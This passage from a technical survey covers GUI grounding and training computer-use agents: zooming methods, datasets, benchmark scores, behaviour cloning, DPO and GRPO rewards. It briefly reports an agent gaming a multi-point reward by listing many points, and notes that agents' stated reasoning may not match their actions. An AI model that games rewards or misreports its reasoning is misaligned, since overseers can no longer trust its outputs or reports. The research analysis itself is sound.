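Suppose a crop of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels starts at (1920, 0) on the larger screen. The 10-pixel icon is 10 pixels wide again, and an answer of (0.3, 0.2) within the crop maps back to (2496, 216) on the full screen. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, showed how much cropping can help. The best existing model scored 18.9%, while a search in which a planner narrowed down the area step by step reached 48.1% without further training.

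A crop can also remove the toolbar or panel that identifies the target. Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady (2026), in *GroundCascade*, measured both effects on ScreenSpot-Pro. Zooming corrected 184 wrong answers from the model Indeed-UI-32B and made 42 right answers wrong, which raised its accuracy from 73.7% to 82.7%. Their method uses the distance between the first and second answers to detect likely errors. If the two lie within 1% of the screen's width and height, the method accepts the second answer. This happened in 1,191 cases, and 9.8% of those answers were wrong. In the remaining 390 cases the error rate was 40.3%, so the method also ran a smaller second model. If the two models still disagreed, it cut a new crop that covered all the candidates and requested one more prediction. Accuracy rose to 85.3%, at an average of 2.56 model calls per click. Running the second model on the same number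 of randomly chosen cases helped much less.

Chen and colleagues' method searches more widely. It samples several first answers, zooms in on up to four areas, draws a red ring around each new answer and has the model check whether the ringed element matches the instruction. It then repeats the search inside the most promising area. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 23.6% to 53.6%, but in their configuration a single click can take 29 model outputs. The accuracy of GTA1-7B, a model already trained for grounding, fell slightly on three of eight benchmark settings.

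Developers can also teach a model to zoom in. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B learned to crop and inspect images from a teacher's examples and scored 75.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 81.2%. *GUI-C²* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find a rough location and then refine it, and reached 46.4% with only 4,624 examples.

### Training data, from web pages to expert demonstrations

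According to *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026), the first computer-use agents mostly picked a screen element by number from a list instead of predicting coordinates. Software made the list, often from the page's code or from the accessibility tree (the description of the screen that an operating system keeps for screen readers). SeeClick, UGround and OS-Atlas, all from 2024, helped replace this method with models that predict coordinates from the screenshot. Their datasets contain about 3 million, 9 million and 14.5 million labelled elements respectively, mostly from the web.

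These three models are now outdated. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists their scores on ScreenSpot-Pro as 1.1%, 31.1% and 18.9%, well below those of the general-purpose models of 2026. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the benchmark's text targets but only 4.0% of its icons. Feizi and colleagues suggest this is likely because automatic harvesting from web pages favours elements that contain text, while desktop software has many small controls with no label.

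Xie and colleagues built their dataset, Jedi, to fill such gaps by splitting knowledge of interfaces into three parts.

- For icons, they collected images from GitHub and popular websites, and extracted more from the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu software.
- For components such as sliders and dropdown menus, a language model rewrote example code from standard interface libraries to suit particular uses, such as a slider for an air conditioner. Rendering the code gave both the picture and the exact positions.
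- For layouts, they exported design templates from Figma, where designers had already labelled the elements, and added screenshots from real applications.

This produced 4 million examples. Some train the model to predict a position from an instruction, and others train it to write a description from a box. Accuracy was still rising when the team had used all the data, and training on a mix of the three parts improved it more steadily than training on one part alone.

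To test the result, the team made OSWorld-G, a set of 564 instructions on ordinary desktop screenshots. It covers text matching, element recognition, layout, fine manipulation (such as placing the cursor between two characters) and refusal. Each example took about half an hour of human work. Training on Jedi raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 31.4% to 54.1% on OSWorld-G and from 27.6% to 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The OSWorld-G gain may slightly overstate the benefit of the data, because the benchmark's screenshots and some of Jedi's layout screenshots both come from agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks.

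Feizi and colleagues took the opposite approach and built their dataset, GroundCUA, from human labels. Annotators designed and carried out more than 10,000 tasks in 87 open-source desktop applications. The team kept 56,000 frames, each from just before an action, and the annotators drew a box around every visible element, an average of 64 per screen. A language model then wrote instructions from the boxes and labels. Some instructions describe the element, and others give its function ("Open a new tab") or its position relative to other elements ("the icon between 'Undo' and 'Redo'").

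After supervised fine-tuning on 700,000 of these instructions, GroundNext-7B scored 50.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 67.2% on OSWorld-G, about 11 and 13 points above Jedi-7B. The claim that it needed less than a tenth of the earlier data is based on a count of 9 million examples for Jedi, but 700,000 is 17.5% of the 4 million that Xie and colleagues newly synthesised. In a better test, Feizi and colleagues trained the same base model on 100,000 examples from each of five datasets with identical settings. GroundCUA gave the highest average by a clear margin, so the model did learn more from each of its examples. Those examples also cost more each and cover only the desktop. On ScreenSpot v2, which includes phones and websites, GroundNext-7B scored 89.3% and Jedi-7B 91.7%.

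### The best scores of late 2026

NorthCUA has the highest ScreenSpot-Pro score, 93.3%. Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady cite 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, but the NorthCUA team's tests gave it 80.0%. Differences in prompts, image size or permission to zoom could explain the gap, which is large enough to make small leads between laboratories meaningless. Among systems specialised in interfaces, GroundCascade leads the benchmark's official leaderboard.

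*GroundAnything* (2026) probably has the best single-model result on OSWorld-G, at 81.2%. It speeds up grounding by generating several tokens in parallel. Other teams use a refined version of the test, whose instructions require no knowledge of the software, and some leave out the 54 examples whose target isn't on the screen. *RISE* (2026) reports an overall score on the refined version that includes those examples.

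| Benchmark | System | Accuracy (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | NorthCUA, largest model | 93.3 | Developers' own test |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7 or 80.0 | Two different reports |
| | GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5 | 87.9 | Chooses crops for a general-purpose model |
| | GroundCascade | 85.3 | Two specialised models, with zooming |
| OSWorld-G | GroundAnything | 81.2 | Single model |
| OSWorld-G, refined | GroundCascade | 88.4 | 510 visible targets only |
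| | Hunmin-CUA | 86.8 | The same 510 targets |
| | RISE | 75.2 | Includes absent targets |

GroundCascade's score of 88.4% corresponds to 451 correct answers. If the test had also included the 54 instructions whose targets are not on the screen, and GroundCascade had clicked something each time, it would have scored 80.0%.

### Errors of location and errors of meaning

A model can click the wrong place because it misjudges the target's position or because it chooses the wrong target. The refined instructions in OSWorld-G help to separate these two errors. For example, Xie and colleagues changed "Open the filter function for search settings" to an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. The target's size and position stay the same, but the model no longer has to know that a funnel means "filter". In tests by Chen and colleagues, the refined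 instructions raised GTA1-7B's score from 55.1% to 67.6%, so more than a quarter of its errors came from misinterpreting the original instructions.

With refined instructions, Jedi-7B performed about as well as UI-TARS-72B, a model ten times its size. Xie and colleagues conclude that small models can already locate things on the screen well enough, and that large models perform better mainly because they contain more knowledge about software.

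Models can also confuse identical elements. "Close the top notification bar" may refer to one of several identical crosses that can be told apart only by their position. UI-Vision, a benchmark for desktop applications, scores instructions that rely on position separately. Jedi-7B scored 12.8% on instructions that describe a position relative to other elements, compared with 32.3% on basic instructions and 30.5% on those that name a function.

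The remedies for the two kinds of error can work against each other. A closer crop helps a model place the cursor between two letters, but it may hide the heading that distinguishes one cross from another. Knowledge of software helps with the funnel but not with a target that resizing has blurred. A developer can't tell from a single accuracy figure which problem to work on. *GlassGround* (2026) lists newer tests that can help because they vary the target's position, overlapping windows, the layout or the wording under controlled conditions.

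### Targets that are not on the screen

When an instruction cannot be carried out, the agent should end the attempt instead of clicking something similar. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) distinguishes two such cases. An instruction can contradict itself, such as a request to save a file by clicking "Delete", or it can conflict with the screen, such as a request for the red button when all the buttons are blue.

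OSWorld-G tests the second case with 54 refusal examples, such as a request to open Firefox when no Firefox icon is visible. Xie and colleagues trained Jedi for this with 2.6 million extra examples, made by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. The extra examples barely helped, and Jedi-7B refused correctly in only 4 of the 54 cases (7.4%). UI-TARS never refused correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with lower overall accuracy than Jedi-7B, scored 38.9%.

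The mismatched pairs were probably too easy. A request to sort a spreadsheet column is unrelated to a screenshot of a photo editor, so a model can learn to refuse just by noticing that the two don't match. In the test, the screen is the right kind but the target is missing, and there is often a plausible substitute, such as the Thunderbird icon, which resembles the Firefox one. Training on examples like these might work better, but someone has to check that the target really is absent.

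Later grounding models have made uneven progress on refusal. According to *RISE*, GUI-Actor-7B and GUI-Libra-8B score 0% on refusal with the original instructions. GUI-Actor's design may contribute, since its patch weights always add up to 1 and some patch always has the highest weight. On the refined set, the RISE model's overall accuracy is 5.9 points higher than that of GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, but their refusal scores are almost the same, at 42.6% and 42.5%.

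The usual benchmarks give developers little reason to fix this. Every ScreenSpot-Pro example has a target, for instance, and a wrong guess scores no worse than no answer. Some methods already collect a signal that could help. Chen and colleagues ask the model whether each ringed element matches the instruction, but they use the answers only to rank the candidates, so the method clicks the top-ranked one even when all of them are poor matches.

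### Grounding within a whole task

In a real task, unlike in a grounding test, the agent has to decide what to click and get many clicks right in a row. Misclicks compound, as labelling errors do in a recorded trajectory. At 95% accuracy per click, 20 independent clicks would all succeed only 36% of the time. Agents can often see a mistake in the next screenshot and correct it, so this figure is too pessimistic when misclicks are harmless, but not when one sends an email.

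Better grounding helps most when grounding is the weakest part of the system. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o to plan each step and write an instruction for it, and Jedi-7B to find the position on the screen. GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks. With Jedi-7B, it completed 22.7% within 15 steps and 27.0% within 100.

After that, the benefit can level off. When Feizi and colleagues paired GroundNext-3B with OpenAI's o3 as the planner, the combined agent completed 50.6% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 23.0% for o3 alone. Jedi-7B with the same planner had completed 51.0%, even though GroundNext-3B scores about 10 points higher than Jedi-7B on both ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G. Most of the remaining failures probably came from planning or involved targets that both models could already find.

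Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-EPG*, write the division of labour between the two models as

(plan, action type, typed text) = planner(task, screenshot, history)

coordinates = grounder(screenshot, plan)

The grounder doesn't receive the task or the history. Suppose the user wants to approve one supplier's invoice, and the screen lists several invoices, each with an "Approve" button. If the plan is only "click Approve", the grounder can't tell which row to click, however accurate it is, so the planner has to include the supplier's name. Zhao and colleagues trained their planner to write such plans by rewarding those that led a group of grounding models to the right element. Their pair of 7-billion-parameter models got 58.4% of the steps right on a web benchmark, compared with 57.2% for the previous best system.

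Besides simplifying the training data, using separate models lets developers replace the planner when a better one appears, or use one whose weights they can't change. But any information the plan leaves out doesn't reach the grounding model.

A single model has the task, the history and the image together, so it can choose the right "Approve" button without describing it. But it has to learn both skills without either making the other worse. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes one solution. The team trained specialised versions of a model for grounding, CAPTCHAs, phones, websites and desktops, then used them as teachers for one final model. The teachers scored the final model's own outputs. When the final model chose the right type of action but the wrong coordinates, training concentrated on the action and gave less weight to the reasoning before it.

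Single models now have stronger results than planners paired with a separate grounder, although no one has compared the two designs with the same base model and the same data. A separate grounder more than doubled o3's success rate because o3 was poor at finding things on a screen. The leading general-purpose models of late 2026 score 80% or more on ScreenSpot-Pro by themselves, so they have less to gain from a grounder. Agents such as Qwen-CUA complete over 85% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified with one model. A separate grounder is still a sensible choice for a team whose planner reasons well but locates elements badly and can't be retrained.

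## Navigation fine-tuning: learning sequences of actions

An agent that can find any button must also learn which one to press next, and developers have far less data for teaching this. In the open datasets that Qin and colleagues gathered for UI-TARS, labelled web elements outnumbered web trajectories by about 2,300 to one. The trajectories averaged 7.1 steps, so they contained roughly 45,000 actions. Trajectories are scarcer because software can label elements by the million, while each trajectory requires someone to pursue a goal and record every screen and action.

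### Behaviour cloning

The standard way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning, which is supervised fine-tuning on trajectories. Developers cut a trajectory into steps and turn each step into a training example. This is how the second step of the file-renaming task from the first section would look:

| Part of the example | Content | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rename draft.txt to report.txt | No |
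| History | The first screenshot, the first thought and RightSingle(212, 340) | No |
| Current screenshot | The open menu | No |
| Thought | "The menu is open and contains 'Rename', so I'll click it." | Yes |
| Action | Click(268, 522) | Yes |

*UI-Mate* uses the next-token loss from pre-training, computed on the rows marked "Yes" and divided by the number of tokens in those rows. This gives every step the same weight, however long its thought is. Within a step, all tokens count equally, so if the thought takes 190 tokens and the action takes 10, the action supplies only 5% of the terms in the loss, although only the action changes anything on the computer.

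Raw recordings need a lot of processing before they fit this format. One task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of tools, data and models for computer-use agents, merges these into clicks, drags, typed text and shortcuts. Each action also needs the right screenshot. Just before a click, the pointer is already over the target, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is. OPENCUA therefore uses the screenshot from just before the mouse started moving. Tencent's team corrects the same problem in its human recordings, and takes a later frame if the screen had not finished loading.

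Teams disagree about how much history to include. In tests by Wang and colleagues, several screenshots worked much better than one, but going from three to five added little and used 3,000 more tokens. Including past thoughts as well as past actions didn't help, and the team suspects that errors in old thoughts distracted the model. Tencent's *UI-Mate*, by contrast, reports that keeping past thoughts at test time raised the fine-tuned model's score by 3.4 points. Also including them in fine-tuning added about 2.9 points on long tasks that span several applications, but almost nothing on short ones. Task length may explain part of the disagreement, since most OSWorld tasks are short enough for the agent to manage without a record of its thoughts. Tencent also used a larger and newer model, which probably wrote more reliable thoughts.

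### Where the trajectories come from

Wang and colleagues built the AgentNet dataset by recording annotators with a tool that runs in the background on their own computers. The dataset has 22,625 tasks from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps. The team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five.

Plain behavior cloning on about 27,000 trajectories gave a success rate of 4.4% on OSWorld. A model trained with written reasoning, more screenshots and a mixture of other data reached 18.5% with a similar number of trajectories. Data from other operating systems seems to have helped. A model trained on 7,000 Ubuntu trajectories completed 9.8% of OSWorld's tasks, which run on Ubuntu. The model that reached 18.5% was trained on 3,000 more trajectories from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS.

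The team's largest model, OpenCUA-72B, completed 45.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 5.0% for its base model. Its training data included both human recordings and 8,000 rollouts by OpenAI's o3 working with the Jedi grounding model.

Recording people is slow, and someone has to think of the tasks. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, reverse the order by exploring the software before writing the tasks:

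1. A rule-based program clicks, types and scrolls its way through an app or website and saves the screenshots before and after each action. GPT-4o supplies text for the input fields.
2. GPT-4o describes what each action did, such as "click the dropdown to display options".
3. GPT-4o then invents a larger task that could include this action, such as changing the app's settings.
4. GPT-4o attempts the task, which produces a full trajectory.
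5. A judge model, also based on GPT-4o, scores the trajectory from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence.

Training samples each trajectory in proportion to its score, so a trajectory scored 5 appears five times as often as one scored 1. Sun and colleagues keep the failures because even an incomplete attempt contains useful steps. When they kept only complete trajectories, the model did slightly better on tasks that required planning but worse at carrying out single instructions.

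Training on 1,000 trajectories from exploration, averaging 6.4 steps each, raised Qwen2-VL-7B's success rate on AndroidWorld from 0.9% to 17.4%. The best alternative, 1,500 trajectories for tasks that GPT-4o invented without exploring first, raised it to 9.8%. On WebArena, a benchmark of working websites, the exploration data raised the model's score from 7.5% to 10.8%, while trajectories for tasks invented in advance slightly lowered it. Trajectories in which GPT-4o carried out tasks written by people also gave worse results than the exploration data, perhaps because some of the tasks didn't fit what the apps could do. Trajectories that people both planned and performed worked better than the exploration data, which retained a little over 80% of their benefit. These agents received a text description of the screen's elements as well as screenshots, so their scores aren't directly comparable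 with those of agents that use only screenshots.

A more capable agent can make the exploration step unnecessary. *UI-Mate* describes large numbers of agent rollouts on constructed tasks, from which a judge model selects the successes. The judge first discards tasks that are ambiguous, impossible or already done at the start, along with attempts in which the environment failed. It then lists everything the instruction asked for and keeps the trajectory only if the screenshots and actions support every item. (A later section covers the reliability of such checks.)

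Keeping only successful trajectories biases the data towards tasks that agents can already do, and short, easy tasks accumulate. Tencent counters this by sorting tasks into a tree of capabilities and generating more tasks for capabilities with few examples. Performance on tasks across several applications rose by 15.5 points after this change, although the team notes that the comparison wasn't controlled. Using real documents instead of generated ones also lengthened the average office trajectory from 38.5 to 58.4 steps. Tencent still adds human recordings to cover work that agents rarely complete.

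*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) uses the smallest dataset, 312 Windows tasks that two annotators recorded in one day. For each recorded step, the team gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the screenshot and the history and sampled nine alternative thought-action pairs. This turned about 2,700 human steps into 27,000 training examples. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on different versions of the data and tested it on WindowsAgentArena-V2, their corrected version of an existing benchmark.

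| Training data | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.9 |
| 312 human trajectories | 17.2 |
| 3,120 full trajectories by Claude | 26.2 |
| 312 human and 2,808 Claude trajectories | 26.9 |
| 312 human trajectories with nine alternatives per step | 36.0 |

Claude itself completed 32.6% of the benchmark's 141 tasks, so the student's lead over its teacher is about five tasks and could be due to chance. Its lead over the model trained on Claude's full trajectories, which completed 26.2%, is more convincing. He et al. explain that Claude's mistakes accumulate over a full trajectory, while each alternative starts from a screen that a competent person had reached. Producing the alternatives also took 3 hours instead of 900, because no virtual machine had to carry them out.

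However, the comparison puts Claude's trajectories at a disadvantage, because the team trained on all 3,120 of them, including the failures. If Claude succeeded about as often on the training tasks as on the benchmark, around two thirds of those trajectories failed. Filtering them as Tencent does might have closed much of the gap. The alternatives have a weakness too, since nobody knows whether they would have worked. The history in every example also follows the human's path, so the model is never trained on what happens after one of the alternatives.

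The improvement also depended on the base model. The same data raised the 7-billion-parameter version only from 5.0% to 6.4%. The team examined the larger model's successes and found better planning and self-correction, but no clear improvement in software knowledge or grounding. Apparently, a few hundred trajectories can teach a strong model how to approach a task, but they don't supply the other skills a weak model lacks.

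### Adding reasons to recorded actions

Except where annotators think aloud, a model usually has to write the thoughts for recorded actions. The simplest way is to show the model the correct action and ask for the reasoning that leads to it. Qin and colleagues began with this method, known as ActRe:

tₙ = VLM(instruction, earlier steps, oₙ, aₙ)

The vision-language model (VLM) receives the current screenshot oₙ and the recorded action aₙ and writes the thought tₙ. The VLM is instructed to write thoughts that show habits such as splitting a task into parts, noticing when a part is complete and correcting mistakes.

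Because the VLM is given the click before it writes the reason, this method can produce reasons that fit the click but are wrong, as in ByteDance's pilot study. If someone wants to turn a page sideways and clicks "Format", the VLM can write a reason for that choice, but it could have written one for "File" just as easily.

Qin and colleagues therefore added a method that hides the recorded action from the model. An early version of UI-TARS receives only the instruction, the history and the screenshot, and generates several pairs of thoughts and actions, (t̂₁, â₁), (t̂₂, â₂) and so on. The team keeps a thought only if its action matches the recorded one, âᵢ = aₙ. In the example, they discard thoughts that lead to "File" or "Insert" and keep one that leads to "Format".

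This is a better test, but a poor thought can still pass it by luck. If a dialog box offers only "OK" and "Cancel", a thought that misreads the message will often lead to the right click. The method also produces no thought for steps that the early model never gets right, which are where good reasoning would be most useful.

Most of the other teams show the model the action and then check the thoughts it writes. Wang and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet the action, with a red mark at the click position and an enlarged image of the area around it. They use a second prompt to have a model compare the screenshots before and after the action and look for mistakes in both the step and the thought. The OSWorld score was 15.3% with this reflective reasoning and 11.5% with shorter thoughts. Tencent rejects thoughts that refer to information the agent would not have had.

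Longer reasoning isn't always better. Wang and colleagues trained their model to answer in three formats: the action alone, a thought and an action, or a description of the screen followed by both. At test time, the model scored 16.9% with the action alone, 18.5% with a thought and an action, and 17.6% with the longest format, whose descriptions often included irrelevant details. Training only on the thought-and-action format lowered the score to 13.1%. The mixture may have helped partly because the action-only examples put the entire loss on the action.

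An agent's thoughts may not show why it acted, because in many of its training examples another model wrote the thought after the action was fixed. The thought can still affect the action, since the agent writes it first and has it in context when choosing what to do. In tests of UI-TARS by Qin and colleagues, turning thoughts off clearly lowered success on AndroidWorld, for which the model had no matching training data. On three benchmarks with matching data, a single attempt went slightly better without thoughts, because the model sometimes reasoned about things that weren't on the screen.

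Those results show that writing a thought changes an agent's behaviour, but they don't show that the stated reason determined the action. A developer could test that by changing the reason and seeing whether the action changes too. Selecting thoughts that lead to the right action doesn't show it either, because the agent might have taken the same action with a different thought. An agent's statement that it "checked the total" is therefore weak evidence that it did, and Tencent's judge accepts such claims only if the screenshots support them.

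### How small errors compound

Wrong decisions compound over a task, as misclicks do. If errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, an agent that is right at each step with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

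An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish about 36% of 50-step tasks. To finish 90% of them, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time. Tasks this long are realistic, since UI-Mate's median attempt on Tencent's office benchmark takes 71 steps.

Both assumptions are wrong, and they distort the result in opposite directions. If an agent with 98% accuracy per step noticed and undid half its errors, its success rate over 50 steps would rise to about 61%, ignoring the extra steps this takes. But errors also cluster, because one wrong click can lead to screens that the demonstrations don't cover.

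Tests on recorded steps don't reveal this problem because they return the agent to the demonstrator's path after every answer. At 98% accuracy, an agent tested this way makes one mistake in 50 steps on average. If it worked alone and never recovered from a mistake, it would spend about 19 of the 50 steps off the correct path. The two kinds of test can give very different results, as they did for UI-TARS. On the version of AndroidControl that gives only the overall goal, the 72-billion-parameter model got 74.7% of single steps right and the 7-billion-parameter model 72.5%. On whole tasks in AndroidWorld, they scored 46.6% and 33.0%.

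Small changes in the environment can lead an agent to take different actions. Wang and colleagues ran one of their 7-billion-parameter models repeatedly on OSWorld with random sampling turned off, so identical inputs should have given nearly identical outputs. Minor differences, such as the system date, still changed the results. The model completed 20.1% of the tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once in 16 runs.

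Demonstrations are also poor at teaching an agent when to stop, because each trajectory contains only one example of stopping. He and colleagues trained an agent on trajectories of which more than 90% had 15 steps or fewer. When they raised its step limit from 30 to 50, its score fell from 36.0% to 31.4%. The agent often failed to recognize that it had finished and went on to undo its own work.

### Learning from mistakes

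Most recordings contain no mistakes because annotators remove them, so the agent has no examples of how to recover from one. Qin and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly click an unresponsive button. To provide examples of recovery, they collected UI-TARS's failed attempts and had annotators write two kinds of correction.

Suppose the agent wants to bookmark a page but closes the tab by accident. For an error-correction example, the annotator goes back to the screen before the mistake and supplies the right action, a click on the bookmark button. For a post-reflection example, the mistake stays in the history. The annotator writes a thought that acknowledges it and an action that starts to repair it, in this case reopening the closed tab. If the mistake is at step τ, the examples are

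error correction: (instruction, o₁, t₁, a₁, …, o_τ) → (t*_τ, a*_τ)

post-reflection: (instruction, o₁, t₁, a₁, …, o_τ, t_τ, a_τ, o_τ₊₁) → (t*_τ₊₁, a*_τ₊₁)

The asterisks mark the annotator's versions. The loss covers only the part after the arrow; otherwise, the second example would also train the agent to close the tab. Wang and colleagues use their annotators' natural mistakes in a similar way. They keep a flawed step in the history, leave it out of the loss and point out the problem in the next thought.

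Supervised fine-tuning on these examples raises the probability of the correction but makes no direct use of the mistake. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Qin and colleagues applied as their last stage, uses both:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log (π_θ(a′|s) / π_SFT(a′|s)) − β log (π_θ(a|s) / π_SFT(a|s)) ) ]

Here s is the instruction and history, a is the mistaken action, and a′ is the corrected one. π_SFT is the model before this stage, and it stays fixed. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the new model may move from π_SFT.

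Suppose β is 0.1, and the old model gives the correction a probability of 0.2 and the mistake 0.6. Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693. If training raises the correction's probability to 0.4 and lowers the mistake's to 0.3, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it can also fall when both probabilities drop, as long as the mistake's drops by a larger factor. DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that the correction becomes more likely.

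DPO raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld from 18.8% to 22.7%, or about 14 more of the 369 tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only one point, from 17.7% to 18.7%, which could be noise even though the scores are averages of three runs. Both models had already trained on a selection of the corrections in the previous stage, so the larger model's gain suggests that explicitly discouraging mistakes helps beyond imitating the corrections.

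These corrections come after the attempt is over, and they go out of date as the model changes and starts making different mistakes. For UI-TARS-2, ByteDance had annotators correct the model during the attempt. An annotator follows the current model as it works on a live machine, and at each step either accepts its proposed thought and action or replaces them. The machine carries out the chosen action, and the model continues from the resulting screen. The examples therefore cover situations the current model gets into, and the annotator can see whether a correction works, but a person has to pay attention to every step.

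Systems from 2026 leave more of this work to models. The teacher models for UI-Venus-2, for example, give feedback on mistakes that the final model makes. This is cheaper than human correction, but a teacher can give useful feedback on a bad situation only if it can recover from it. *UI-Mate* describes a simpler use of failure. Tencent takes tasks on which agents failed or got stuck, breaks them into single operations, and adds these to the tasks for new rollouts. The new rollouts start in freshly built environments, so the model practices the difficult operation but not escaping from the screen where the earlier attempt got stuck.

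Even after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of trajectories, agents remain inconsistent. OpenCUA-72B completed 45.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks on average in a single attempt, but solved 53.2% at least once in three attempts. The model can already complete the tasks it solves only some of the time, but it needs to do so more often. More demonstrations might help, but the agent's own successes and failures on those tasks are more direct evidence of which actions to reinforce.

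## Reinforcement learning on single actions

An agent can learn from its own successes and failures without a working computer, as long as each attempt is a single action. Grounding needs only a screenshot, an instruction and a labelled box. The agent clicks, software checks whether the click is inside the box, and training adjusts the agent's weights based on the result. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks uses the same mathematics.

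### From a reward to an update

Let x be the screenshot and instruction, y the agent's output and R(y) its reward. The objective is the expected reward under the policy:

J(θ) = E[R(y)], y ~ π_θ(· | x)

The second part means that the outputs come from the current model, not from a dataset. If a click earns 1 for hitting the target and 0 for missing it, J is the share of clicks that hit. All 1,189 points inside the "Submit" button now earn the full reward, whereas supervised grounding counted only one of them as correct.

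Training increases J by following the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[A(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. A(y) is the advantage, the reward for y minus the reward the agent was expected to get. The update makes y more likely if A(y) is positive and less likely if it's negative, and the further A(y) is from zero, the larger the change. Supervised fine-tuning takes the same kind of step, but with A fixed at 1 and with outputs that someone else chose. In reinforcement learning, all the tokens in an output share one advantage, so the update doesn't depend on which digit of a coordinate was wrong or whether a thought was useful.

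The advantage requires an estimate of the expected reward. PPO, an older method that a later section covers, usually trains a second network to supply it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek developed for mathematical reasoning, samples several outputs for the same input and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N)) / std(r₁, …, r_N)

Suppose the agent tries to click the "Submit" button eight times and hits it twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each hit gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each miss gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

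| Hits out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a hit | Advantage of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. If ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the agent sampled it, training maximises

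min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token from a hit stops contributing once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. Many teams also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Why the difficulty of the examples matters

When all eight clicks hit or all eight miss, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the example. This happens in about 92% of groups when the agent hits the target either 1% or 99% of the time, but in fewer than 1% of groups when it hits half the time.

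Developers therefore test the base model on each example and discard the ones it always gets right or always gets wrong. For *GUI-R1*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with about 14 million examples of grounding and simple instructions. They sampled ten answers to each and kept the examples that had both right and wrong answers, which left 140,000, or 1%. The selection goes out of date during training because examples that were once difficult become easy.

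Teams can also give more weight to the harder of the remaining examples. In *GUI-C²*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) rate difficulty mainly by how many of eight trial clicks hit the target. They also consider the target's size, how far from it the clicks landed and how widely the clicks scattered. Training on the same examples without the weights lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 46.4% to 43.7%.

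Neither method helps with examples on which every click misses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiGUI-G1*, describe a user who asks to search for an object with the camera. The right target is the Google Lens icon, but an agent that is sure it should click "Camera" samples the same wrong answer every time. Their solution is to let the agent list several points in one output. If it lists N points and the k-th is the first correct one, the reward is

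1 / √(N × k), or −1/N if every point is wrong

A single correct point earns a reward of 1, a single wrong point earns −1, and an answer with four points, all wrong, earns −0.25. The agent therefore does best by giving one point when it is sure and listing alternatives when it is unsure. At test time, only the first point counts.

On ScreenSpot-Pro examples that the 7-billion-parameter base model had missed in all 16 attempts, this method reached 17.4%, compared with 10.8% for ordinary single-answer training. But without a penalty for points on a straight line, the agent learned to gain reward by listing an average of 8.2 points, and its accuracy dropped to 37.0%, compared with 46.5% for single-answer training.

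### What a click should earn

The hit-or-miss reward gives a click one pixel outside the button the same score as a click on the other side of the screen. Several teams have tried rewards that give partial credit. The examples below use the "Submit" button, which is 80 pixels wide and 32 high. The agent outputs a box, and software clicks its centre. Unless stated otherwise, the box is the same size as the button.

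| Centre of the agent's box | Hit | Overlap | Distance | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the button's centre | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 38 pixels to the right (inside the button) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.983 | 0.64 |
| 20 pixels below (outside) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.991 | 0.46 |
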